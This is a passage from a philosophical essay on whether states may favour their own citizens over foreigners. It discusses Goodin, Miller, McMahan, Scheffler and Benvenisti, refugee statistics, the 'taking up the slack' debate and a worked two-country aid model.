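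Other philosophers deny that only some of us have positive duties just because each of us can do only so much. *The Universal Scope of Positive Duties Correlative to Human Rights* (2018) argues by analogy that everyone has them. Positive and negative duties both serve to secure people's rights, and since the negative ones are universal, we have reason to think the positive ones are too. Goodin can agree, because he also starts with positive duties that everyone has and uses the assignment only to settle who acts on them. This helps explain why he thinks outsiders must step in when a state fails. They had the duty all along, and the assignment excused them from acting on it only while somebody else did.

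A similar question arises about companies. *Two approaches to stakeholder identification* (2004) contrasts two views of a company's responsibilities. On the first, a company owes special duties only to groups with which it has a particular relationship. The second, the "assignment approach", treats its responsibilities as pragmatic rules derived from general moral considerations. Suppose a chemical company has never dealt with the people who live around its plant. On the assignment approach, the company might still be responsible for them because it is in the best position to protect them from a leak.

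### Efficiency as a reason

McMahan objects that administrative efficiency is the wrong explanation of parents' duties even when it implies the right conduct, and that it doesn't reliably imply the right conduct. The argument assumes that people are usually best at helping those closest to them, because they know them better, care about them more and live nearby. McMahan thinks this fails for rich people in a very unequal world. They know that the poorest people in other countries need food and medicine, and they can supply both through charities such as Oxfam, while poor people's own families and compatriots often can't. Efficiency would therefore require the rich to divide their resources much more evenly between their families and strangers.

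Goodin would welcome much of this for nations, since he also thinks that rich countries should do more for foreigners. It is more awkward for him when applied to families. In a footnote, he considers well-off Swedes who know that the welfare state will feed their children if they don't. This might seem to imply that they should send all the food in the house to starving people in Africa, who will otherwise get nothing. Goodin replies that one of their more important duties is to organize politically so that Sweden as a whole provides the help, and that they need not try to do it all themselves. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't say what the parents should do if they organize and lose the election. It would also be strange for a mother to think of feeding her child as something she does only because Swedish politics has made it efficient.

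The objection has less force against Goodin's account of governments. He says the strongest arguments for partiality appeal to people's need to build their lives around particular attachments, and that these arguments support close personal ties much more than impersonal ones such as nationality. McMahan, who bases compatriots' duties on gratitude and fair play, comes close to this view of nations. A minister also misses nothing important about her responsibility if she thinks of it as a job that someone had to do. A health minister who moves to the finance ministry no longer has any special responsibility for hospitals, and nobody thinks she has betrayed the patients.

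Still, the citizen whom the ministry treats may think that his compatriots owe him treatment because he is one of them, and that a foreign government that treated him equally well would be doing him a kindness. Goodin has to say that he is mistaken about why they owe him treatment. That counts against the theory, though less than having to tell a child the same thing about her parents would.

### Putting the poor in charge of the poor

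If states exist to divide up general duties efficiently, the present division is strange. Goodin reports David Miller's objection that it makes no sense to put badly off people in charge of other badly off people and well-off people in charge of the well-off. This is like a hospital assigning its sickest patients to the doctors with the fewest drugs and telling the other doctors to stay on their own wards.

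Goodin answers that this is an objection to existing borders, not to his theory, which lets us see what is wrong with them. If some states have more people to look after than they can support, his theory calls for a reallocation. The reply is fair within limits, because a theory of what borders are for does not have to justify the borders we have.

Miller's objection remains a problem if we expect the theory to explain the duties people actually have now. Malawi's health ministry seems to have as strong a duty to its patients as Norway's has to its own, although no sensible system would have given it so many patients and so little money. Goodin can reply that the ministry is still the patients' assigned protector and that they will usually fare better than if it abandoned them, but this makes its duty a stopgap until there is a better arrangement. Many Malawians would probably say that they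 would owe one another help even if the world's resources were divided fairly, and that the unfair division makes this help harder to give. Miller can agree with them, but Goodin can do so only if a fair system would still have made Malawians responsible for one another.

### Volunteering to become a colony

Other critics thought Goodin's theory had an absurd consequence. Goodin says that a state unable to carry out its responsibilities should receive help or be reconstituted, and a poor state could be reconstituted by volunteering to become a colony of a rich one. A country whose hospitals were failing could ask a richer country to take over, much as a town might replace its lifeguard.

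Goodin replies that this would follow only if the country's citizens had no very strong interest in governing themselves, and if the colonial power looked after them rather than exploiting them. He suspects that anyone who finds the proposal absurd doubts at least one of these conditions. If the doubt is justified, colonization does not follow from his theory. Colonial powers have usually failed to meet the second condition, so it alone rules out most of the cases the critics had in mind.

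Something like the critics' example happened in Newfoundland, a self-governing dominion of the British Empire. After debt and the Great Depression brought it close to default, its legislature gave up self-government, and from 1934 a commission appointed by Britain ran the country. In 1948 Newfoundlanders voted narrowly to join Canada. Many bitterly regretted the loss of independence, but the decision was not absurd, and people argued about it in much the terms that Goodin's conditions suggest.

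Goodin's reply allows a large role for the interest in self-government, which is one thing Miller values about nations. Goodin can treat it as an interest like any other, so that people who care enough about governing themselves have a claim to keep their state even if another would run their hospitals better. That claim gives others a reason to leave their government in place, but it does not show that the government should treat a citizen before an equally ill foreigner.

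## Can a state hold a prerogative of its own?

A government might be allowed to put its own citizens first even if nothing requires it to. Such a permission would be a prerogative in Scheffler's sense. Whether governments can have one depends partly on why he thought people do.

### The personal point of view

Scheffler started from Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarianism attacks people's integrity. Suppose a cellist has built her life around music, but the world would be slightly better off if she gave it up and raised money for malaria nets. A utilitarian must tell her to stop playing. Williams thought this would cut her off from the convictions behind her actions. Scheffler replied that almost any moral theory would tell her to stop if things got bad enough, so the complaint can't just be that she might have to stop. He thought the real trouble was that utilitarianism lets her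 give time to music only in strict proportion to its value from an impersonal standpoint, even though nobody comes to care about music that way.

A consequentialist might answer that the cellist need not know about this requirement. If believing it would damage her, by consequentialist standards she should not believe it. Scheffler did not settle whether this answer works, because he thought there was a reason for the prerogative either way. Each person has her own point of view, from which she makes plans and judges how well her life is going. From that point of view, her projects matter more than their impersonal value would warrant, because they are hers.

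Consequentialists can take some account of this too, by counting the hardship of giving up a project and trying to let as many people as possible carry out theirs. Scheffler calls this the maximization strategy. But once they have counted the cellist's hardship, her attachment to music makes no further difference to what she may do. Scheffler's own "liberation strategy" frees her, within limits, from having to do what is best overall. He does not claim to prove that this strategy is better, and he allows that the choice might depend on a person's ultimate moral attitudes.

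Scheffler discussed governments only briefly, and he left open which of three views is right. On the first view, a government is not a person, so it has no prerogative and must do what is best overall. On the second, it may give its citizens' interests somewhat more weight, much as each citizen may give more weight to his own. Scheffler compared this with Thomas Nagel's view that states may favor their populations, "though not at any cost whatever to the rest of the world". On the third, citizens create a government as an instrument and instruct it to use the prerogatives they already have.

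### Does a state have a point of view?

Collins writes in *Distributing States' Duties* that philosophers increasingly agree that states, like people, are moral agents, with duties distinct from those of their members. States have clear rules about who belongs and their own procedures for making decisions, and they can carry those decisions out.

States also take on projects. *The Transfer of Duties* (Collins and Lawford-Smith 2016) gives the example of the 2012 Olympics. Britain acquired a duty to host the Games by making an agreement with the International Olympic Committee, although no individual Briton had a prior duty to bring them to London. A state can even have agent-relative duties. Australia owed Aboriginal people an apology for forcibly taking children from their families, and it could not have hired Norway to apologize instead. Kevin Rudd, then prime minister, apologized on Australia's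 behalf in 2008.

These examples show that a state can have reasons of its own, but Scheffler's argument also requires an agent whose own life can go better or worse. The cellist would lose something she has built her life around. If Britain had lost the Games, many Britons would have been disappointed, but Britain has no life beyond theirs that would have gone worse.

Scheffler's formula limits the good an agent may forgo to *M* times the agent's own sacrifice. If a state has no well-being to sacrifice, that limit is zero, and the state may never choose the worse outcome, however large *M* is.

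A defender of the state could count its citizens' losses as its own. Suppose the health ministry's patient and the five people abroad would each live another 50 years with treatment. Saving the five is better by 200 years of life, and the patient would lose 50, so the ministry may save the patient instead if *M* is at least 4. The patient himself could reason this way about medicine he already owned. But an unrelated doctor choosing between him and the five could not count his loss as her own. If the ministry can, we need to know why, since a private hospital might say the same of its customers and a racist club of its members. The obvious answer is that the citizen has a special tie to the state, but then that tie justifies the favoring, rather than the state's having a point of view of its own.

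McMahan doubts that a person's point of view can justify most kinds of partiality. A mother may put her son first because he is her son, not because she cares about him more than about other children. If caring were enough, racists could defend their partiality in the same way. Appealing to people's real interests instead of their feelings does not help either. Parents usually benefit from a relationship with their children, but that benefit is not the reason they should look after them.

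Duties are an even greater problem, since they don't depend on how a parent feels. A father owes them to his child, not to himself. McMahan concludes that such reasons come from the relationship, which people can recognize from any point of view.

Scheffler's prerogative is a poor model for what most people believe about governments. If a ministry's reason to treat citizens came from what mattered to the state, a regime that had stopped caring about its people would be free to neglect them. This doesn't refute the prerogative, which is only a permission, and Scheffler later explained special responsibilities by relationships rather than by the prerogative.

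Being a moral agent may even leave a state with less freedom than its citizens have. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, argues that the considerations that excuse individuals from a duty often give the state one. One such consideration is that other people's needs are endless. A conscientious person who tried to meet them all would give up far too much, partly because she would be doing the share of everyone who shirked. A state can make everyone contribute, so meeting the same need may require very little of each person. Goodin concludes that the group has a strong duty to do what no individual has to do alone, if it can do so without undue sacrifice.

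The cellist need not sell her cello to pay for a clinic, but ten million taxpayers may be able to pay for it with a few cents each. This argument is less decisive between countries, because a small country that takes on world poverty can't make other countries pay, which puts it in much the same position as the cellist. At some point it may reasonably say that it has done enough. But this excuse is based on cost, and would be just as good if the country's citizens had no special tie to one another.

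If governments really had to do what was best overall, the cellist's own prerogative might not be worth much, because the state could tax away whatever she was free to keep. Scheffler answered that force has considerable drawbacks, so forcing people to give things up will often not be best. He added that being forced to give something up is different from being morally required to give it up voluntarily. That distinction is sound, but it doesn't stop the state from taking her cello. People who care about their prerogatives have reason to want a government that respects those prerogatives, and perhaps one that exercises them on their behalf.

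### What citizens can pass to the state

If the state acts as its citizens' agent, it may not need a point of view, because it can act on their reasons. Collins and Lawford-Smith explain how this could work for duties. In their example, an earthquake strikes a poor community of a hundred people and destroys everything ten of them own. None of the other ninety can do much alone, but each has a duty to do what she can. They set up a board of five, which assigns tasks such as baking bread or housing two of the victims.

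To pass on her duty, each person must do what she can to create a group that can help. She must also want the group to act for her, tell it so, and do what she can to have good reason to believe it will. The group then acquires a new duty with the same purpose, rather than taking over her original one. Her duty was limited by how little she could do, and the group's duty demands more because the group can do more.

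A national health service fits this pattern. Suppose compatriots owe one another medical care. Hardly any of them could pay for a neighbor's kidney transplant alone, but together they can pay for thousands. Some will pay only because they have to. Collins and Lawford-Smith discuss a climate change sceptic who pays his petrol tax only because he fears punishment. They say the state has not acted on his behalf, since he never wanted it to, but has only "dissolved" his duty by securing the good he should have helped to secure. Someone who resents paying for his neighbor's transplant is in the same position. The state does not act for him when it pays the surgeon, but if he owed the money anyway, he can't complain that it took something he was entitled to keep.

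However, this gives the state a duty, not a prerogative. A ministry that has inherited its citizens' duty to care for one another has to carry it out. It also inherits their duties to foreigners. Collins and Lawford-Smith think individuals have duties to help limit climate change, make trade fairer and protect human rights abroad, and can pass these to their state. So the ministry may have duties to both the citizen and the five, and the transfer doesn't determine which should come first.

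Permissions are harder to pool than duties. Suppose that compatriots may put one another first but don't have to, and that three million of the country's ten million taxpayers would rather fund the clinic abroad. When the ministry treats the citizen instead, it spends their money on something they would have chosen not to fund. It can't say they owed the patient this money, because we are supposing that they didn't. Nor can it say that it is using their permission for them, since being allowed to do something is different from wanting it done. Unlike the tax sceptic, who was failing in a duty, these taxpayers have done nothing wrong, and Scheffler might well call them generous.

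Groups often settle such disagreements by voting. If a choir votes to spend its dues on a party instead of giving them to charity, the singers who lose the vote have little to complain about, because they chose to join and can easily leave. Most citizens didn't choose their state and can't easily leave it, but it could let dissenters redirect part of their taxes. Italy, for example, lets taxpayers choose whether a small share of income tax goes to the state's own charitable and cultural projects or to a religious body. A health service could hardly plan if taxpayers could redirect its whole budget, so there are good practical reasons to let the majority decide. But those reasons only explain why the minority should accept the result. Voting can't give the majority permission to put compatriots first if it had none before. Scheffler similarly held that citizens may not use a government to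 give their own interests more weight than their prerogatives allow.

It is also unclear which permission the majority would be using. Lange distinguishes permissions to favor oneself from permissions to favor one's intimates. A taxpayer may keep some of her money for herself, but that is irrelevant once she has paid her taxes, because treating the citizen instead of the five saves her no money. She would need a permission to put one stranger ahead of five others because he is her compatriot. Whether she has that permission depends on the relationship between compatriots, which Miller and his critics dispute.

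Insurance is an exception. Each taxpayer may buy health insurance for herself even if the money would save more people elsewhere, and ten million taxpayers may do so together. This is probably the best case for a pooled prerogative. But like a mutual-benefit society, the pool would leave out people born with severe disabilities, and it would do nothing for the three million who would rather have given the money away.

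People also can't always pass on a permission when they want to. A mother may save her own child before two strangers, but asking a lifeguard to do the same doesn't make it permissible for him, because he has his own duties to all three. An accountant, by contrast, may help a client keep money that the client has no duty to give away. Whether a state is more like the accountant or the lifeguard depends on whom it holds its power for.

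### States as trustees

A fiduciary is someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit, as a trustee or guardian does. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), the legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent argue that states are fiduciaries too. In their view, international law gives a state authority to govern only if it secures equal freedom for the people subject to its power.

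A guardian who looks after an orphan's inheritance has a good deal of discretion and may, for example, choose between two schools. But he may not spend the money on himself or give it to a poorer child, however generous that would be. If a health ministry is like this guardian, it may not give its citizens' money away out of generosity either. The comparison therefore supports a duty to put one's own people first and leaves little room for an optional prerogative.

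The people to whom a state owes loyalty include non-nationals such as the Turkish welder in Germany, who is as subject to German power as any citizen, so Criddle and Fox-Decent's theory is closer to Blake's than to Miller's. They also hold that states are fiduciaries of humanity, so this loyalty does not exclude everyone else. Benvenisti (2015) reports in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* that Criddle has explored an idea from the seventeenth-century jurist Grotius that other states can become temporary guardians of people whose own state treats them with intolerable cruelty.

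The Israeli legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti (2013) extends a government's duties further toward outsiders. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, he compares the older conception of sovereignty to owning a large estate separated from its neighbors by rivers or deserts. Today, governments make everyday decisions that shape the lives of foreigners who have no say in them. He concludes that a government is a trustee for humanity as well as for its own people.

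His summary of the article for an online *AJIL Symposium* (2013) gives three reasons. Peoples can't control their own lives if each decides alone on matters that affect the others. All individuals have equal moral worth, so a government must justify treating foreigners differently. And the earth belongs to everyone, so a state owes others an explanation for keeping part of it to itself. The last idea is old. Grotius borrowed Cicero's comparison of the world to a theater, where people have a right to their seats during the show but don't own the building.

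The duties Benvenisti derives are modest. Governments must consider foreigners' interests, give a voice to the people they affect, and accommodate them when doing so involves no loss. If a state could release water from a dam on Tuesday or Friday with equal ease, it should choose the day that suits farmers across the border. In a catastrophe, it may have to accept some losses as well. These duties hold even if other states don't reciprocate. Benvenisti kept them minimal to leave states room to prefer their own citizens, and because states lack adequate ways of sharing larger burdens.

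Benvenisti also had in mind that empires once described themselves as trustees for the peoples they conquered. Under his version of trusteeship, foreigners can speak when a state makes decisions at home, but the state gets no license to intervene abroad. For a similar reason, he is wary of relying on global taxes to help the poor, which he thinks would still treat them as objects rather than agents.

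Benvenisti's account of where sovereignty comes from is close to Goodin's, since both see the division of the world into states as an arrangement that has to serve everyone. But he does not say how much priority citizens should have, only that states may have good reasons to put them first. Miller, who also thinks states owe outsiders reasons, could accept most of this. On Benvenisti's view, the ministry would have to hear from the five, or someone speaking for them, and could then treat its citizen anyway. It would still be less free than the cellist, who can spend an evening practicing without consulting anybody.

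International lawyers disagree about how far the law already reflects this idea. Benvenisti sees it in the rule against abusing one's rights and in rights of passage through straits. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on the research project he led says the law already imposes some duties toward outsiders. In 2025 the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in an advisory opinion on climate change. Benvenisti (2026) argues in *Trustees of Humanity* that the opinion supports his theory because it rejects a purely domestic view of sovereigns' responsibilities. But the Court was discussing fairness between generations, so its opinion offers little guidance on how a ministry should divide its health budget.

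### Legal discretion

"Prerogative" was a legal term long before Scheffler used it. In English law it refers to powers the Crown can use without Parliament's consent. James I compared the power of kings to God's, but as Benvenisti recounts, Chief Justice Edward Coke held in 1610 that the king could not change the common law without Parliament. Later in the century John Locke called even the legislature's power "a fiduciary power to act for certain ends", which the people could take back. Prerogatives of this kind give rulers discretion within limits that others set.

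Modern states have a similar discretion toward one another. International law leaves most decisions about a country's health budget to that country. If the Swedish government thinks the ministry should have saved the five, it may protest or pay for the clinic itself, but it may not seize the ministry's money. This restraint is sensible even though ministries sometimes choose badly. Foreign governments make mistakes too, and powerful ones have often used other people's welfare as an excuse to dominate them. Goodin would give states a narrower discretion. He would make them responsible for results, such as protecting the ozone layer, and let them decide only how to achieve those results.

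The right to make a decision does not morally justify whatever is decided. A rich woman may be legally free to leave everything to her yacht club, and a court may enforce her will, but her destitute brother can still have a serious moral complaint. Similarly, the ministry's legal discretion means that other states must let it decide, but gives it no reason to choose the citizen over the five, since the same discretion would protect it from foreign interference if it funded the clinic abroad.

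## What does a state owe when other states cannot protect their people?

The health ministry can defend its choice more easily if the five people abroad have a government that will try to save them. Many people have no such government because their state has collapsed, persecutes its own citizens, or is too poor to run a decent hospital. The accounts of compatriot partiality differ most in these cases.

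### Goodin's condition

Goodin thinks a government may press its own citizens' claims and ignore everyone else's only if everyone else has a competent protector too. He compares governments to lawyers. A defense lawyer may fight as hard as she can for her client, and leave the other side to look after itself, because the other side also has a lawyer. It would be wrong to fight that hard against someone who has no lawyer. Similarly, a trade minister may bargain hard for her own farmers against a minister who is bargaining for his, but not at the expense of people who have nobody bargaining for them.

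States that want to concentrate on their own citizens must therefore make sure, before anyone gets into trouble, that everyone has a state able to protect them. Similarly, bathers who don't want the job of rescuing one another must appoint a lifeguard.

The residual responsibility for a woman with no state to protect her falls on all states as a group, so no particular state has a duty to take her in. But Goodin thinks any state would be wrong to press its citizens' claims strongly to her disadvantage, and would do nothing wrong by giving her a home. The principles of a mutual-benefit society, by contrast, would require it to turn away a boatload of refugees who seemed likely to cost more than they would contribute.

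When a duty falls on everyone in general, each can easily leave it to someone else. A hospital can assign a doctor to a patient who is on no doctor's list, but nobody has that authority over states. Goodin cites Christian Wolff and the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, who thought an exile could live anywhere in the world with the host country's permission. They thought the country could refuse only for good and special reasons, such as a real shortage of what its existing members needed. Under this rule, a country that refuses must at least explain why.

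### Refugees and stateless people

According to UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026), the United Nations refugee agency's annual report, the world had 41.6 million refugees at the end of 2025, including people in similar situations and 6 million Palestinians under a separate agency's care. Another 68.7 million people had fled conflict or violence within their own countries. With asylum-seekers, the total was 117.8 million, or about one person in 70. The total fell in 2025 for the first time in a decade, largely because many people went home, often to places that were still unsafe. It had not changed by April 2026, according to UNHCR's *10 things to know about the Global Trends* (2026).

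Most refugees are still citizens of some state on paper, but stateless people are citizens of none. UNHCR counted 4.5 million stateless people at the end of 2025 and thinks the true number is much higher, because many have never registered with anyone. The largest group is the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar who number about 1.8 million, of whom 1.2 million live as refugees in Bangladesh. In 2025, a total of 46,100 stateless people acquired a nationality. At that rate, it would take nearly a century to reach everyone UNHCR has counted, even if nobody else became stateless.

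Goodin's theory applies directly to stateless people such as the Rohingya. The system that was supposed to give everyone a protector has left them without one, and any state could correct the mistake by making them citizens. Miller's theory offers them less. The Rohingya may have strong claims on one another as members of a people with a shared history, but they have no state that could meet those claims, and most of them have very little with which to help one another.

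In practice, the residual responsibility falls mainly on nearby states. UNHCR reports that 65 percent of the refugees in its care live in countries next to their own, and that low- and middle-income countries host 68 percent of them. Chad alone hosts 1.5 million. In 2025, UNHCR estimated that 2.9 million refugees needed resettlement in another country, but only 81,800 arrived through resettlement or sponsorship, down from 188,800 the year before.

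These figures don't show that putting compatriots first is "ordinarily" wrong, as Goodin suggested it might be. Some of the people UNHCR counts have a protector, such as Ukrainians in Germany, and Ukraine's government is trying to protect those who have fled to safer parts of the country. But the figures also leave out the people on whom Goodin's claim mostly depends, those who have never fled and whose governments can't afford to look after them.

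### Miller's protection gap

Miller thinks a state has a comparatively weak duty to step in when another state fails to protect its people. He compares it to an individual's duty to rescue a drowning stranger, which most people think applies only when the rescue places little burden on the rescuer. He suggests that the rescuer should accept risks like those she already runs in daily life, such as driving a car. By that standard, few states would have to send soldiers into another country's civil war.

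States could agree in advance to help one another. Miller thinks citizens might well accept such an agreement for floods and earthquakes, since almost any country might need help one day and the burden on each would be moderate. He doubts they would accept it for civil wars and genocides. People in stable democracies do not expect to need rescuing from these, and a few of their soldiers would bear most of the burden. So he would let each state decide case by case, within limits.

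He admits that this will sometimes leave a "protection gap", in which people whose rights are under attack can legitimately demand protection and everyone who could provide it can legitimately refuse. Goodin could accept that a particular rescue is too dangerous, but not that states may leave the gap open and go on favoring their own citizens as before, because in his view their permission to favor them depends on there being no such gap.

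Miller applies his reasons to military intervention, where they are strongest. They are much weaker as reasons not to admit refugees or pay for a clinic, since neither kind of help endangers soldiers. A state that refuses such help needs a different excuse, and a common one is that it has already done more than its neighbors.

### Taking up the slack

Miller (2013) examines this excuse in "Taking up the slack?", a chapter of *Justice for Earthlings*. Suppose five people are drowning and five equally good swimmers are standing on the bank. Each swimmer's fair share is one rescue. Three swimmers each pull someone out, and the other two walk away. Miller asks whether justice requires the three to go back in, if they can do so without great sacrifice or danger.

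Miller thinks the three who stayed have done what they owed, and that responsibility for the people still in the water belongs to the two who left. If Bert steals Anne's money, it would be good of Charles to help her get it back, but Charles does her no injustice if he doesn't. He adds that someone who accepts in advance that she must cover for other people isn't treating them as responsible agents. She is like a mother who asks her small children to help clear the table but knows that the job is hers.

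This applies only to people who could help and choose not to. If the other two swimmers had frozen with fear, Miller thinks the remaining three would have to divide the pair's share among themselves. He also denies that other people's shirking normally entitles anyone to do less than her own share, a response he calls "grouching".

To support his view, Miller imagines a bystander who can't swim and can't make the two deserters come back, but who could force the other three back into the water by threatening them. Miller thinks it would be wrong to do so. Since duties of justice are characteristically ones that others may enforce, he concludes that the three have a different kind of duty to go back in, which he calls a humanitarian obligation. It is still serious, in that we can blame one of the three for ignoring it, and she may have to break a promise to fulfill it. The people in the water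 also have a complaint against her, though their main complaint is against the two who left.

The distinction matters for governments because they spend other people's money. Miller thinks a state may compel its citizens to contribute to its fair share of a duty of justice, but finds this more problematic when the state is making up for others. He asks what citizens must contribute after a famine or civil war for which a foreign government is mainly to blame, but gives no general answer. Yet states tax people to pay for museums and space probes, which nobody has a duty of justice to provide. If a majority may spend everyone's taxes on those, it is hard to see why it may not spend them on a humanitarian obligation.

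Suppose the five patients abroad are dying because an earthquake has destroyed their hospitals. Their government cannot treat them, so on Miller's view other states may owe them help as a matter of justice. If they are dying because their president stole the health budget, helping them begins to look like doing what he should have done. Goodin rejects this distinction and holds that back-up responsibilities apply whatever the reason for the failure. He seems right about what the patients can ask for, since they are just as ill and no more to blame when the president has stolen the budget, though the theft is a good reason to make him repay the money.

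### Replies to Miller

In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a case from the philosopher Peter Singer in which ten children are drowning and ten adults could save them. On one view, if only one adult is left to help, she has the same duty whether the others have walked off or are blocked by a fallen tree. Miller replies that people, unlike trees, are responsible for what they do. Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out that we don't usually think a wrongdoer's responsibility is a reason to withhold help from the victims. A surgeon can treat a stabbed man without denying that his attacker is responsible for the stabbing.

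They also criticize the philosopher Liam Murphy, who defends a similar limit on what people must do. Murphy holds that individuals' duties are fixed, fair shares of a group's duty. If so, these shares should stay the same when the need shrinks, just as they do when others shirk. If one adult had already pulled out all ten children, each of the others would apparently still have a duty to rescue a child.

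Owen (2018), in *‘Taking up the Slack’ in the Context of Refugee Protection*, applies the problem to states, using an example of one failed state and five working states with equal capacities. The failed state's only neighbor protects 12 units of refugees. Three others protect 4 units each and refuse to take more. The fifth protects 6, which is its fair share. According to Miller, the fifth state has done all that justice requires. Owen thinks it must take 3 units from the overburdened neighbor, so that each protects 9.

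Owen argues that states together owe refugees effective protection, and that this comes before fairness among the states. If each state stops at its original share, refugees suffer because states failed to make one another comply. He compares this to a neighborhood that could enforce a rule that everyone take a turn as a lifeguard but chooses not to. Thirty children get into trouble, and three of the five lifeguards rescue four each and go home. The remaining two must rescue nine each, because they belong to the community that let the others leave.

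Owen is replying to Matthias Hoesch, whose position falls between Owen's and Miller's. Hoesch thinks a state must not send refugees back into danger once they reach its border, even if it has already done its share. But it may try to stop more from arriving, as long as it doesn't force other countries to do more than it does. Owen objects that this favors states far from the places refugees are fleeing. Australia can intercept boats, but Chad can't as easily stop people from crossing its long land border with Sudan.

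Hoesch also doubts that the world's states form a community like Owen's neighborhood, and asks what right a group of mostly selfish states would have to force a conscientious one to do more. Owen concedes that the point is reasonable under present conditions, but says the conscientious state still has the duty. That seems possible even if duties of justice are enforceable in principle, because the three states that shirked may lack the standing to enforce this one.

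Owen's most damaging objection concerns the point from which Miller counts states' fair shares. A state could say that it does its fair share for human rights by protecting its own people's rights and not violating anyone else's. Most refugees exist because some other government failed to do this. Protecting refugees would then count as taking up another state's slack, and no other state would owe them protection as a matter of justice. Miller wants to avoid that conclusion, so he has to explain why the persecuting government's failure gives other states new duties of justice, but one of those states' failure to do its share gives the rest only a humanitarian obligation.

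### Deciding which state should help

States rarely agree on what each one's fair share is, although the examples so far have assumed that everyone knows. Miller lists several reasons why a particular state might be responsible for people in trouble, such as being nearby, sharing their culture, having a historic connection with them or being especially able to help. These reasons often point to different states. For the Rohingya, being nearby points to Bangladesh, shared culture perhaps to Malaysia, historic connection to Britain, which once ruled Myanmar, and ability to help to many rich countries.

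In *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, Brooks describes Miller's wider theory, which also considers who caused the harm and who benefited from it. Miller says there is "no algorithm" for weighing these connections and that we have to rely on our intuitions. Brooks thinks Miller is wrong to look only to nations, because organizations such as the Catholic Church also have a shared identity and responsibilities, and already help many of the world's poor. A church can provide food and schooling, but it can't give a stateless child a passport.

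Collins treats such connections as different sources of a duty, and the strength of each source depends on the situation. If a mountaineer is badly hurt, the strongest member of the team should help him down, since he may need carrying. If he is only slightly hurt, it might be better to send his closest friend. If another climber caused the accident, perhaps she should go. Several sources may also apply to the same person and together give her a duty that none would create alone.

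Collins uses this idea to decide how a state should divide the costs of its duties among its own members. Her method first divides the cost among the sources of the duty according to their strength, then divides each part among people according to how far that source applies to them. She doesn't propose it for dividing duties among states, but it could be adapted. Suppose that protecting the refugees from a war costs $9 billion, and that responsibility for starting the war matters twice as much as the ability to help. The invader would owe $6 billion for starting the war, and all the states able to help, including the invader, would share the other $3 billion. Dividing the whole bill by wealth would be simpler, but it would let an aggressor pass most of the cost of its wars to others.

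Sometimes the state that owes a share no longer exists, as with a fallen empire that caused the harm. Collins discusses a similar shortfall within states, where everyone who took part in an old injustice has died. She suggests that living members may have to cover the shortfall if they have reasons of their own to help, for example because they still benefit from the injustice. Miller could accept the same answer for states, since a fallen empire cannot do its share. He and Goodin would still disagree about an invader that is able to do its share but refuses.

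### An illustration with two countries

A state may also be willing and reasonably well run but lack the resources to protect its people. In that case, Goodin would reallocate resources among states. How much rich countries would have to give up depends on the rule used for reallocation.

Countries A and B have equal populations. A has 100 units of resources per head and B has 10. Each person's welfare is the logarithm of her resources, so an extra unit does ten times as much good in B as in A. But only 70 percent of aid arrives. If A gives away *t* units per head, it keeps 100 − *t* and B ends up with 10 + 0.7*t*.

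An impartial government would try to maximize total welfare, log(100 − *t*) + log(10 + 0.7*t*). Giving slightly more lowers the welfare of A's people at a rate of 1/(100 − *t*) and raises that of B's people at a rate of 0.7/(10 + 0.7*t*). A should keep giving until the two rates are equal, which happens when 0.7(100 − *t*) = 10 + 0.7*t*. This simplifies to 60 = 1.4*t*, so A gives about 43 units. A remains somewhat richer than B because 30 percent of the aid is lost on the way.

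Now suppose A counts its own citizens' welfare double. The weighted welfare loss from giving one more unit becomes 2/(100 − *t*), and A should stop when 0.7(100 − *t*) = 2(10 + 0.7*t*). This simplifies to 50 = 2.1*t*, so A gives about 24 units.

Finally, suppose A only has to raise B to a floor of 20 units, enough for a minimally decent life. Then 10 + 0.7*t* = 20, so A gives about 14 units.

| Rule | A gives | A ends with | B ends with |
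|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone equally | 43 | 57 | 40 |
| Count A's citizens double | 24 | 76 | 27 |
| Raise B to a floor of 20 | 14 | 86 | 20 |

Even if A counts each of its own citizens twice as much as a person in B, it has to give away almost a quarter of what its citizens have. To justify giving nothing, it would have to count each of them at least seven times as much.

Miller's view is closer to the floor than to the double weight, since he asks only that everyone have enough. If A had 200 units instead of 100, it would still have to give only 14 under the floor, but 57 under the double weight. Miller might ask for less than 14, because he generally puts social justice at home before the duty to step in. If a second country were as rich as A, each one's fair share would be about 7. If that country refused to give its share, A could give its own 7 and leave B at 15, and Miller would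 say that A had met its duty of justice but not its humanitarian obligation.

Goodin's theory doesn't settle which rule is right, because it doesn't specify exactly what everyone owes everyone. If our general duty is to do as much good as possible, A should give 43 units, but if it is to see that everyone has a state able to meet their basic needs, the floor may be enough. Goodin and Miller could then agree on 14 units and still disagree about whether A may improve its own schools first, and whether it must make up for what a rich neighbor won't give.

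If both countries start with 100 units, the disagreement disappears. A small transfer then lowers the welfare of A's people by 1/100 per unit and raises that of B's people by only 0.7/100, so even the impartial government gives nothing. The government that counts its citizens double also gives nothing, and B is already far above the floor. With A still at 100, the impartial government would give only if B started below 70, and the government that counts its citizens double only if B started below 35.

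These accounts would recommend nearly the same conduct in a fair world, so only cases from an unfair one can show which of them a person holds. Someone who thinks it obviously right that Denmark looks after Danes and Sweden looks after Swedes has not yet taken a side, since a strict impartialist would probably agree. To find out whether she thinks the tie between compatriots matters in itself, we would have to ask her whether Denmark may still put Danes first if Chad cannot protect its own people.

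## May a state harm or endanger foreigners to protect its citizens?

Denmark's choice about Chad concerns only how much help to give. States also protect their citizens in ways that hurt people elsewhere, such as bombing towns from which militias fire rockets or letting power plants emit gases that warm the planet. Miller, McMahan and Goodin disagree about why a state may favor its own citizens, but they largely agree that it has the most latitude to do so when it gives benefits, less when it prevents harm, and least when it causes harm.

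### Benefits, rescue and harm

McMahan finds this order in the family. A parent is most free to favor his own child when giving benefits, because a gift is often more than morality requires, so nobody can complain of being left out. (He may not do so where need or merit ought to decide. A teacher, for example, may not give his daughter a better grade because she is his daughter.) Rescue is less optional, but a parent may still save his own child before two strangers. The relationship counts for much less once saving the child means harming somebody else, and a parent may not kill another child for organs.

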